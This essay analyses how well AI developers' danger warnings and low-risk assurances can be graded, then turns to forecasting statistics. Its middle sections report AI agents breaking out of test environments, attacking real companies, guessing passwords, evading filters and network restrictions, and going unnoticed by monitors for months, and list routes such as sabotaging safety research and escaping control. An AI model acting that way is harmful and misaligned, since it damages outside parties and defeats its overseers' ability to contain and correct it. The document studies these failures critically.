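| July 2023: AI may be able to fill in all the missing steps for a biological attack in 2–3 years | None that settles it | Nobody named |
| April 2024: ASL-3 "this year or next year" | May 2025: ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, as a precaution | Anthropic |
| April 2024: ASL-4 between 2025 and 2028 | Open | Anthropic |
| June 2025: coming models will reach High in biology | July 2025: ChatGPT agent treated as High, as a precaution | OpenAI |
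| November 2025: models will cross High in cybersecurity "in the near future" | February 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High, as a precaution | OpenAI |
| August 2026: OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity | September 2026: Astra designated Critical | OpenAI |

A model rated High in biology could give meaningful help to novices with basic training who want to create a biological or chemical threat. On 18 June 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected "upcoming AI models" to reach this level. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected "some of the successors of our o3 reasoning model" to reach it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk that AI could aid in biological* (2025).

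A month later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice. It reasoned that earlier models had been close to the threshold and that several small improvements could together carry a model across it. The test results were mixed:

- On questions about fixing failed virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models. Even the much older GPT-4o had beaten the average person tested.
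- On ten very hard questions that required a thorough literature search, it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, wrote the questions and ran this test.
- On questions about errors in laboratory protocols, it scored higher than the other models but lower than the median expert.

OpenAI continued this precaution with later models. It treated GPT-5 as High in biology for the same stated reason, and later did the same with GPT-5.5 and a specialized biology model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5. The company also counts a model's refusals as correct answers when it decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. This keeps refusals from making a model look less capable than it is, but it makes a false alarm more likely.

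OpenAI's warnings about hacking followed a similar course. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below the High threshold but that it expected models to cross it "in the near future". OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) then gave one reason for the forecast. On "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text, the scores of OpenAI's models had risen from 27 percent in August to 76 percent in November. The company was now planning "as though each new model could reach" High. Axios replaced "could" with "likely" in its headline, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). When OpenAI later released GPT-5.2-Codex, it repeated its November forecast word for word.

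In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. It had passed all three of the company's tests, but OpenAI called passing them "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating and said it could not be certain that the model had the relevant abilities. Sam Altman was less careful, posting that it was "our first model that hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

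On two of the three tests, GPT-5.3-Codex hardly improved on GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had classified below High. Its capture-the-flag results were about the same. On a set of real flaws in web applications, its score rose from 87 to 90 percent, or about three more successes in 102 runs. The new classification therefore depended either on those three runs or on the third test, a set of simulated networks that OpenAI had built.

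OpenAI had also described the threshold in two ways. In December, it described a High model as one that could create working attacks on well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" with complex intrusions. The February system card described it as one that removed bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations or the discovery and use of important flaws. A model that was only a very good assistant to a human hacker could meet the December description but not the February one.

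### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Astra meeting the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published 25 days later, stated that the model did meet it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

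This claim was much stronger than the earlier ones because OpenAI now said what the model could do. A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI published some of its evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that those flaws might have been in the model's training data, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, which is browser software. Astra did far better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, Astra took over a computer through a hardened browser when the browser opened a file, and it gained full control of a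 hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

Outsiders can check part of this, since V8's maintainers can confirm whether the two flaws are real. The published results may not meet OpenAI's definition, because one browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems. OpenAI itself decided that the evidence was sufficient. It may have had further evidence, or it may have judged that a model able to break these two systems could break others.

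### What outside tests have found

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted who could use Claude Mythos Preview, although the company's policy had no cyber threshold. Mythos Preview at first completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack in three of ten attempts. A later version from the model's development completed it in six of ten.

These results confirm that the model could carry out a long attack from start to finish, at least in a simulation. That supports Anthropic's decision to restrict it, and also OpenAI's forecast of November 2025, if "models" in that forecast included those of other companies. At a success rate of 30 percent, an attacker who can try ten times has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

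The test can't show that the model would get into a well-guarded company. OpenAI says its own simulated networks have no defenders to notice an attack and lack the clutter of a real network, which makes the right path easier to find. Both limits probably apply to the British simulation too. Ten attempts are also too few to show that the later checkpoint was better. With nine successes in total, two equally capable versions would differ by at least three successes more than a third of the time.

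A randomized trial tested the warnings about biology more directly. In it, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with the help of AI models from mid-2025 and some without. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of those without, or four people compared with five if the two groups were about the same size.

The trial is good evidence against the strongest version of the warning. If the models of mid-2025 had supplied most of what a novice lacks, far more than four people would have finished. The result also fits what OpenAI's experts said about ChatGPT agent. Models could already outscore people on written virology questions, but written answers apparently gave little help to someone who had never worked in a laboratory.

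The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. Even if AI had doubled a novice's chance of success, a trial with nine successes in total would have had four or fewer in the AI group about one time in seven. If AI raised the chance by 20 percent, Amodei's figure, researchers would need roughly 6,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. The trial also did not test people with some training, whom OpenAI's experts expected to benefit more.

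The trial covers only the start of the window in Amodei's 2023 warning. It suggests that two years was too early but doesn't rule out three, because the models of 2026 were considerably better. The trial is also the best available evidence that OpenAI's treatment of models as High in the summer of 2025 was a false alarm. OpenAI could accept that without retracting anything, since it never claimed that the models were over the threshold.

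### Why a precautionary classification is hard to refute

When a developer says that it cannot rule out a dangerous ability, it is describing its own evidence. A later study showing that the model never had the ability would not make that statement false. To prove it false, a critic would have to show that the developer could have ruled the ability out with the tests it had, and only the developer knows all the results. OpenAI admitted in June 2025 that its biology assessments were based on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon.

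Developers also have little reason to go back and find out whether an old model was dangerous, since newer models soon replace most old ones. OpenAI did, however, follow its "cannot rule out" statement about Astra with a firm claim about the same model.

Both companies' predictions were accurate in the sense that the classifications took place. But, as with OpenAI's research intern, the company that made the forecast also defined the event and announced the result, and it decided when to release the model. When OpenAI predicted in June 2025 that "upcoming" models would reach High, it was presumably already testing ChatGPT agent, which it released a month later, so it was partly predicting its own decisions.

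Suppose a company will classify its next model as High if the model has the dangerous ability or if the company can't tell. The classification is then almost equally likely whether or not the model is dangerous, so an outsider learns from it mainly that the company is cautious, and very little about the model.

SecureBio, an outside organization, examined ChatGPT agent, and two of its virologists spent about ten hours trying to get dangerous help from the model. But OpenAI's leaders made the decision, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee. Other claims are even harder to check. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review by the writer of the website AI Safety Claims Analysis, complained that a claim to have security controls suitable for a High model would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

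### When a false alarm is worth it

OpenAI replies that it isn't acceptable to "wait and see" whether a biological attack happens before deciding on safeguards. An employee told Fortune (2025) that releasing ChatGPT agent without safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though nobody could say for sure that the model could help a novice do severe harm. *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised OpenAI for classifying the model as High without definitive evidence and called such precaution essential.

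This reply is right if a missed danger costs much more than an unnecessary safeguard. Let F be the cost of the safeguards, M the cost of the harm they would prevent, and q the probability that the model is dangerous. If the safeguards always work, a developer should add them when

qM > F, or equivalently q > F/M.

If the harm from a dangerous model would cost 100 times as much as the safeguards, the developer should add safeguards whenever q, the chance that the model is dangerous, is above 1 percent. Suppose the developer has 100 models, each with a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, and safeguards cost F per model. Adding safeguards to all of them costs 100F. Adding none leads to five disasters on average, which cost 500F. The developer should therefore add the safeguards, even though 95 of its 100 alarms will be false on average.

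Making an excellent decision 100 times does not make the developer a better forecaster. If a grader reads each classification as a 90 percent forecast of danger, the average Brier score is 0.77, which is terrible. That reading is unfair, because the developer thought the probability of danger was only 5 percent. Forecasts of 5 percent average 0.0475, which is barely better than the 0.05 a forecaster would get by always saying zero.

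Developers with very different beliefs can also take the same action. A developer who thought each model had a 50 percent chance of being dangerous would add the same safeguards, but would score 0.25 on average instead of 0.0475. A grader who sees only the classifications can't tell the two developers apart. The cost argument can therefore justify what OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 without showing that either company had a good idea of how dangerous its models were.

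False alarms also do harm beyond the burden of the safeguards. OpenAI warned that Astra's protections would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people who defend computer systems. Amodei said on the podcast that it was "dangerous to cry wolf", because people who see that a supposedly risky model is harmless may stop listening. Such harms raise F, so a warning is worthwhile only at a higher probability. If F were ten times higher in the example above, the developer should act only when q exceeded 10 percent, and classifying models with a 5 percent chance would be a mistake. Even defending the action therefore requires a probability, and neither OpenAI's notices nor its classifications gave one.

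## Assurances that a model's risk is low

Developers also claim that a model is safe enough to use or release. These assurances are harder to prove wrong than warnings, because many of them concern disasters so unlikely that nobody expects to see one. Anthropic has published many of these assurances, with its reasons. From October 2025 to July 2026 it repeatedly rated the risk from its models' misalignment as "very low", and then discovered that some of those models had broken into the computer systems of real organizations.

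### What "very low" referred to

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models that the company had deployed by summer 2025. They found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned models would act on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. The rating began as a practice exercise. Samuel Bowman explained in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that they called the document a risk report and not a safety case because safety cases in other industries usually rest on decades of failure statistics, and AI developers have nothing comparable. The "very low" rating was therefore based on argument rather than a measured failure rate.

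Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, defines the threat as an AI system taking misaligned actions that "irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe". The definition covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate ability to act on their own and hide what they are doing. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists the eight routes to catastrophe that the company considered in August, including sabotaging safety research, hiding backdoors in code for future models to use, and escaping from the company's control. Anthropic excludes harm that people deliberately use a model to cause, according to its report on Claude Opus 4.6.

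So a model could go beyond its instructions without contradicting the rating. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reported that during internal use the model had occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions. An early version, accidentally logged out of a service, tried to get back in by guessing passwords. Such attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored responses, and Anthropic did not think they reflected significant risk, because the model was only trying to finish the user's task.

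| Date | Models | Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those deployed by summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| By May 2026 | Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | The same |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | The same |
| 24 July 2026 | Opus 5 | The same |
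| 14 August 2026 | All current models | Low |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Low |

Anthropic's wording hardly changed although it thought the risk was rising. In April it could say that the risk was higher than before and still call it "very low", because the phrase covers a range of unknown width. Anthropic (2026) also described the risk from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as "low" in the summary of their system card but "very low" in a later section. It corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June.

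The later ratings also depended on earlier ones. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) set out the case for Mythos Preview's rating in April. The company rated Opus 4.8 in May by arguing that it was no more capable than Mythos Preview. In July it rated Opus 5 by comparing it with Fable 5, whose rating rested on the April document. Reusing the April assessment saves work and makes sense if that assessment was sound. But if it was too optimistic, every later card repeated the error, so a grader shouldn't count the five ratings from April to July as five independent forecasts.

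### The break-ins

OpenAI's case came out first, on 21 July, when the company disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

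A company that has agents practice hacking in a closed environment is in effect predicting that the environment will stay closed. This prediction failed twice, since the agents reached both the outside world and each other. It is easier to grade than a rating of catastrophic risk because there is a clear answer to whether the agents got out.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, the company reported three break-ins in 141,006 test runs. It later found a fourth. All four took place during capture-the-flag exercises:

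- In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.
- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or other live data.
- Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 outside systems. It then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's systems.
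- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In each case Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, and Anthropic believed this itself. The model did have access, because someone had misconfigured the test environment, which an outside partner had built.

On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so a misconfiguration can't be blamed. The institute found such actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 percent. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 4 to 15 percent.

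That is far higher than the rate in Anthropic's first search, where six of 141,006 runs ended in a break-in, or about one in 23,500. The two figures are compatible because the institute counted a broader class of actions, and most of Anthropic's runs presumably never brought a model near a real target. When Anthropic later simulated the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Opus 5 did so about 30 percent of the time, although the two models had tried to get around restrictions about equally often in everyday internal use.

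Anthropic therefore learned little from everyday use about what its models would do in an unusual situation. An average over millions of ordinary responses can be accurate and reassuring even if the model usually does the wrong thing in a particular situation.

### Do the incidents count against the Opus 5 rating?

Anthropic published the Opus 5 card on 24 July, the same day it identified the first three break-ins. It had stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the day before. It is unclear whether the people who approved the card knew about the search, and they had presumably written most of the card earlier. But within a month the company had changed the rating to "low" and cited the incidents as the reason.

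A defender of the original rating can argue that the four incidents don't prove it wrong. Opus 5 wasn't involved in any of them. More importantly, a few intrusions into companies' systems are not close to the threat that Anthropic had rated, which was an irreversible increase in the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic found no sign that the models had pursued goals of their own, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. It had also switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards for the tests, and it later found that the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked the first three attacks it disclosed.

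But Opus 5's absence matters less than it seems. At the end of the relevant section, Anthropic applied the rating to "misaligned actions taken by our models", not only to those of Opus 5. It had also justified the rating partly on the grounds that Opus 5 seemed no worse than Fable 5, which is a configuration of the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the model behind the most worrying break-in.

A critic can also attack the evidence. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic relied partly on its monitoring, which had found no overtly malicious actions or serious attempts to evade oversight. Yet the first of the attacks on outsiders had taken place in January, and the company noticed none of them until late July. thezvi asks of the similar argument in the August report, "So, are you sure you would notice?" (He mistakenly treats all 141,006 runs as cases in which a model had open internet access, when Anthropic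 had only identified them as runs where it could have. His question is a good one anyway.)

The structure of Anthropic's argument in August helps to locate the problem. The company divided misalignment into a kind it knows about, an unknown kind that would appear in many situations, and an unknown kind that would appear only in particular ones. For each kind, the risk is

probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents.

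thezvi objects that this is true by definition and that nobody knows how to measure the terms. Even so, the incidents clearly bear on two of them. Anthropic wrote that they had changed its view of how severe the consequences of known misalignment could be, which affects the second term. The months without detection affect the third. Neither requires Anthropic to have found a new kind of misalignment, and it says that it didn't.

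The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company as saying that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", and concludes that Anthropic raised its risk rating because of uncertainty rather than new evidence. This distinction is hard to maintain, because finding out that tests miss things is new evidence, and uncertainty about the tests is part of the risk.

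Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone is 90 percent confident that Anthropic's tests would reveal any serious misalignment. They put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 if the tests are reliable and 1 in 20 if they aren't, which gives an overall chance of about 0.6 percent. Then they learn of several break-ins that the company missed for months, which they think are four times as likely if the tests are unreliable. Their confidence in the tests falls to 69 percent, and their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe almost triples, to 1.6 percent. This happens even though there has been nothing like a catastrophe and they haven't changed their view of the risk if the tests are reliable.

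The incidents count against Anthropic's judgment in giving the rating, because the company was more confident in its monitoring and testing than it had reason to be. They don't show that the rating was false, since it was about catastrophes and none has occurred. "Low" would have been a better rating on 24 July. The mistake was fairly small if "low" is adjacent to the rating Anthropic gave, but without numbers nobody outside the company can tell how far apart the two are.

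### How the companies corrected themselves

Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents as well as its rating. In July, after about a week of investigation, it gave a fairly hopeful account, much of which it withdrew in September.

| Anthropic in July | Anthropic in September |
|---|---|
| The incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". | The models showed two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning and recklessness. |
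| The models mostly believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. | The models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, despite considerable evidence against it. |
| The newest model stopped when it realized that its target was real, which may mean that more advanced models behave better. | When researchers re-ran the model from points in the same record, it usually went on with the attack. |
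| There were three incidents. | There were four. |

The September account rests on better evidence. Anthropic's researchers restarted the models at different points in the records, changed what the models saw, and compared what they did next. When the researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the environment was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but its actions didn't meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence that the environment was real was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorized the attack.

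Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made strong claims about what the models believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". This correction is more useful than the change from "very low" to "low" because it identifies the faulty inference, so readers can check whether the company repeats it. The correction also went against the company's interests, since a misconfigured test would embarrass it less than a misaligned model.

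Later results supported part of the hopeful view from July. In the simulated incident, the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, at about 30 percent compared with 80. But they did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real situations. It also acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe.

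OpenAI corrected itself mainly by stopping work. In August it announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. But on 20 September, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

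OpenAI implied that its new safeguards were adequate when it resumed training in August, but less than four weeks later one of its agents got out again. This was much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI apparently noticed it quickly, but it suggests that the company had again overestimated how well it could contain its models. In September OpenAI set a vaguer condition, saying it would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. A grader can't easily use this condition, because only OpenAI can say when it is confident.

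The last of these corrections was a cancelled release. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters relayed that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. The tests found the problem before customers had the model. Giving up a planned release is expensive, which makes the concern more believable. But outsiders can't tell how dangerous the model would have been, whereas they could eventually check GPT-2 because OpenAI released it nine months later.

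Anthropic has held back a model too. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release a system that seemed more powerful than Mythos. This is weaker evidence of caution than OpenAI's decision, because Anthropic may have had other reasons. thezvi suggests, for instance, that the model may be too specialized for general use or that Anthropic may not want to speed up its competitors.

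### Why mistaken assurances are hard to notice

An assurance about a rare catastrophe will probably look right for a long time even if it is badly wrong, because most likely nothing will happen before the next system card. Developers and reviewers can then easily treat the absence of a catastrophe as support for the next assurance. thezvi warned in May, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, that the lack of a big disaster so far only modestly offsets the growing risk from more capable models.

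METR (2026) gave some weight to such a quiet period when it reviewed Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought several of the supporting claims were weak, and it said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks "without major incidents". METR was right about public use, as far as anyone knows, but the record looked clean partly because nobody had examined it closely enough. In January an early version of the same model had broken into outside systems during a test, and neither METR nor Anthropic knew about it.

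The four incidents came to light only through a series of accidents and outside pressures. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusions. Anthropic started looking only because OpenAI had published its own failure, and it found three of the incidents within about a day. That search missed a set of records containing evidence of the fourth and earliest incident, which had been in Anthropic's files since January. Anthropic discovered those records in August while collecting material for METR, about seven months after the incident.

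Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as bad. This is fairly good evidence against there being many similar break-ins, but it depends on the scan having flagged the relevant records and on Claude's ability to recognize misbehavior by other versions of itself. When Anthropic tested one type of monitor on the known incidents, it missed the one involving Mythos 5.

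Safeguards can fail unnoticed for even longer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, notes that the company had also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web, contractors had 133 million chats with the biological filters off. Anthropic raised its rating for this risk as well, though again no higher than "low". During the gap, the company publicly relied on filters that covered less than it thought, and readers of its system cards had no way to discover this.

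Outside reviewers can catch some errors without waiting for an accident. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research, a separate threat from misalignment, was very low. METR found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It would probably have disagreed with the rating on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but newer evidence indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research in question. Anthropic's conclusion held up better than its argument, so a grader who looked only at outcomes would have missed the argument's flaws.

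METR now has at least eight weeks to investigate the four break-ins, with access to the records and to Anthropic's staff. This access makes METR much more likely than an ordinary reader to find errors. An outsider needs this much access to check an assurance about containment.

Ranking developers by their known incidents is risky because developers that search harder find more. Two companies might each have ten serious break-ins in a year. One searches thoroughly and publishes the eight it finds, while the other finds and publishes two. The first company appears four times as dangerous, although its models behaved no worse and its leaders know much more about them. A company that never searched would have no incidents to report, and all its assurances would appear correct.

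## What a short record can show about a forecaster

Even if every company searched equally hard for its failures and published them all, each would still have a short record. There are only about eight forecasts from the chief executives about AI taking over people's work, and Anthropic's "very low" ratings were not independent of each other. A grader can calculate how much evidence a record this short provides, and psychologists have measured how well people's past accuracy predicts their later accuracy.

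### How many predictions a grader needs

Suppose two forecasters, A and B, predict the same series of unrelated events, each with a true chance of 0.8. A says 0.8 every time and B says 0.6. When an event happens, A's Brier score for it is 0.04 and B's is 0.16. When it doesn't, A scores 0.64 and B only 0.36. In the long run A averages

0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16

and B averages

0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.20.

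So A is better by an average of 0.04 per prediction. But on any one prediction A either gains 0.12 on B or loses 0.28, and the standard deviation of this difference is 0.16, four times the gap. Over n independent predictions, the standard error, which is the typical amount of luck left in the average, is 0.16/√n. With ten predictions it is 0.051, larger than the gap. It takes 64 predictions for the gap to equal two standard errors, a common minimum for taking a difference seriously.

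Even with 64 predictions, the measured gap would fall below two standard errors about half the time by chance. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would need about 125 predictions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap.

The number depends heavily on how far apart the forecasters are. If the true chance is p, A states p, and B's forecast differs from it by d, then the gap is d² and the standard deviation is 2d√(p(1 − p)). The gap equals z standard errors when

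n = 4z²p(1 − p)/d².

Here z is 2 for the two-standard-error rule and about 2.8 for the stricter one. Halving d quadruples the number of predictions.

| B's forecast (true chance 0.8) | Gap in Brier score | Predictions for two standard errors | Predictions for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.01 | 256 | about 500 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 64 | about 125 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | about 28 | about 56 |
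| 0.4 | 0.16 | 16 | about 31 |

A short record can therefore expose a terrible forecaster but can't separate a good one from a fairly good one.

These numbers apply to a grader who wants to declare one forecaster better. Someone who only has to choose whom to listen to can use weaker evidence. After ten predictions, A has a 68 percent chance of being ahead (at least eight of the events happened), a 20 percent chance of being level with B (seven happened), and a 12 percent chance of being behind (six or fewer happened). So it is reasonable to listen to the forecaster with the better score even after ten predictions, though the score doesn't prove that forecaster is better.

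*Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports similar results from a simulation. One forecaster always stated the true probability, and the others stated it with random errors. Over 50 questions, a forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect one about 24 percent of the time. Over 100 questions, a significance test at the 5 percent level detected even a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time.

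Picking the best of many forecasters is harder still. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated tournaments of 100 questions. In 78 percent of cases, a forecaster whose probabilities were typically off by 10 percentage points beat one who was typically off by 15. But when 300 forecasters with errors ranging from zero to 30 points competed, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the very best never won. The best forecasters made nearly identical predictions and so got nearly identical scores, while a few of the many worse forecasters scored higher because their errors happened to point towards what occurred.

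The paradox faded when even the best forecasters made sizeable errors, which is surely closer to the situation in AI. Aldous also assumed that forecasters err independently, but they see much the same evidence and tend to err together. Still, hundreds of people have published predictions about AI, so whoever ends up with the best record will owe some of it to luck.

Comparing companies is also difficult because they predict different events. Suppose one company forecasts only events with a true chance of 0.95, another forecasts only events with a true chance of 0.6, and both state those chances exactly. Their expected Brier scores are 0.0475 and 0.24, even though neither made an error. Tournament organizers handle this by comparing each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question. Someone grading AI developers has to find a baseline for each prediction instead.

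No developer seems to have published anywhere near 64 predictions that a grader could score this way. A company that published ten a year would need more than six years to reach 64 and more than 12 to reach 125.

### Predictions that succeed or fail together

The calculations so far assume that the events are unrelated, but many AI forecasts depend on the same thing, namely how fast the technology improves. If progress speeds up, forecasts of automated coding, automated research and mathematical discoveries will probably all look good at once. Let r be the average correlation between the scores of any two predictions, or, in a comparison of two forecasters, between the differences in their scores. Then n related predictions are worth only as much as

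n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With 20 predictions and a correlation of 0.3, this comes to 20/6.7, or about three. Another 80 predictions of the same kind would raise it only to 3.3, because no number of predictions can be worth more than 1/r.

Nobody has measured r for AI developers, and 0.3 is only an illustration. But even a small correlation greatly reduces how much a record can show. No record, however long, can be worth 64 independent predictions unless r is below 1/64, or about 0.016. So a leader who has been right 20 times about rapid progress may have been right about only one thing, that the trend would continue.

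A developer could gain more from ten predictions on different subjects, such as its revenue, the misuse it will find and the errors its models will make, than from a hundred about test scores. OpenAI's forecasts of misbehavior covered 20 categories, but one simulation produced them all, so a flaw in it could have spoiled many of them at once.

### Quiet years and rare disasters

A few years without a disaster are weaker evidence about a forecaster than a disaster would be. Suppose one developer puts the yearly risk of a disaster at 1 percent, another puts it at 10 percent, and five years pass without a disaster. The first developer gave this outcome a probability of 0.99⁵, or 0.95, and the second gave it 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so the record favors the lower figure by about 1.6 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely to be right should now give the lower one a probability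 of 62 percent.

A single disaster, by contrast, would favor the higher figure by 10 to 1. Each quiet year favors the lower figure by only 1.1 to 1, so it would take about 24 quiet years to match that. The imbalance is worse for smaller risks. If the two figures are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, five quiet years favor the lower one by only 1.05 to 1.

Five years without an incident don't rule out a very high risk. If the risk were 45 percent a year, the chance of getting through five years safely would still be about 5 percent.

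Combining companies' records helps somewhat. Five companies with five quiet years each provide 25 company-years, which favor a 1 percent annual risk over a 10 percent one by almost 11 to 1. But this assumes that the companies' risks are equal, unrelated and constant, even though the models of 2026 can do far more damage than those of 2021. The combined record also can't show which company has the best judgment, since all five have the same record.

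A developer can build a longer record by predicting smaller, more common failures, such as how often its agents will leave their test environment. That record is useful for judging catastrophic risk only if accuracy on common events carries over to rare ones.

### Whether accuracy lasts

Most of the evidence that forecasting skill lasts comes from tournaments about world politics that the US intelligence community has sponsored since 2011. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) covers more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years. The team behind the study, the Good Judgment Project, put each year's top performers into elite groups of "superforecasters". According to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters* (2015), these people stayed highly accurate for two years in a row, whereas lucky winners would have slipped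 back towards the average. The organizers attributed this partly to ability and partly to motivation, practice and the elite teams, so not all of the lasting accuracy came from the individuals.

The project's wider results are less impressive. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports that forecasters' ranks in one season correlated with their ranks in the next at 0.37 and, a year later, at 0.44. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the order never changed, and 0 would mean that ranks in one season didn't help predict ranks in the next.) When researchers randomly split each person's questions into two halves, the correlation between the halves was about 0.75. Both halves came from the same seasons, so a forecaster who read one period's politics correctly presumably did well on both. The lower figures are more relevant to AI developers, because the public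 wants to know whether a company that was right last year will be right next year.

In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), Mark Himmelstein, Pavel Atanasov and David Budescu split the questions in each of two later tournaments into those that resolved first and those that resolved later.

| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 326 volunteers | 547 paid online workers |
| Questions | 188 | 398 |
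| Average number of questions each person answered | about 14 | about 55 |
| Correlation between earlier and later accuracy | 0.36 to 0.40 | 0.54 to 0.66 |

The correlation was higher in the tournament where people answered more questions, as the sample-size calculation would suggest. But the groups also differed in other ways; for example, the paid workers had to make at least five forecasts in every session. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.4 means that the more accurate of two people in the first half has about a 63 percent chance of being the more accurate in the second. At 0.6, the chance is about 70 percent.

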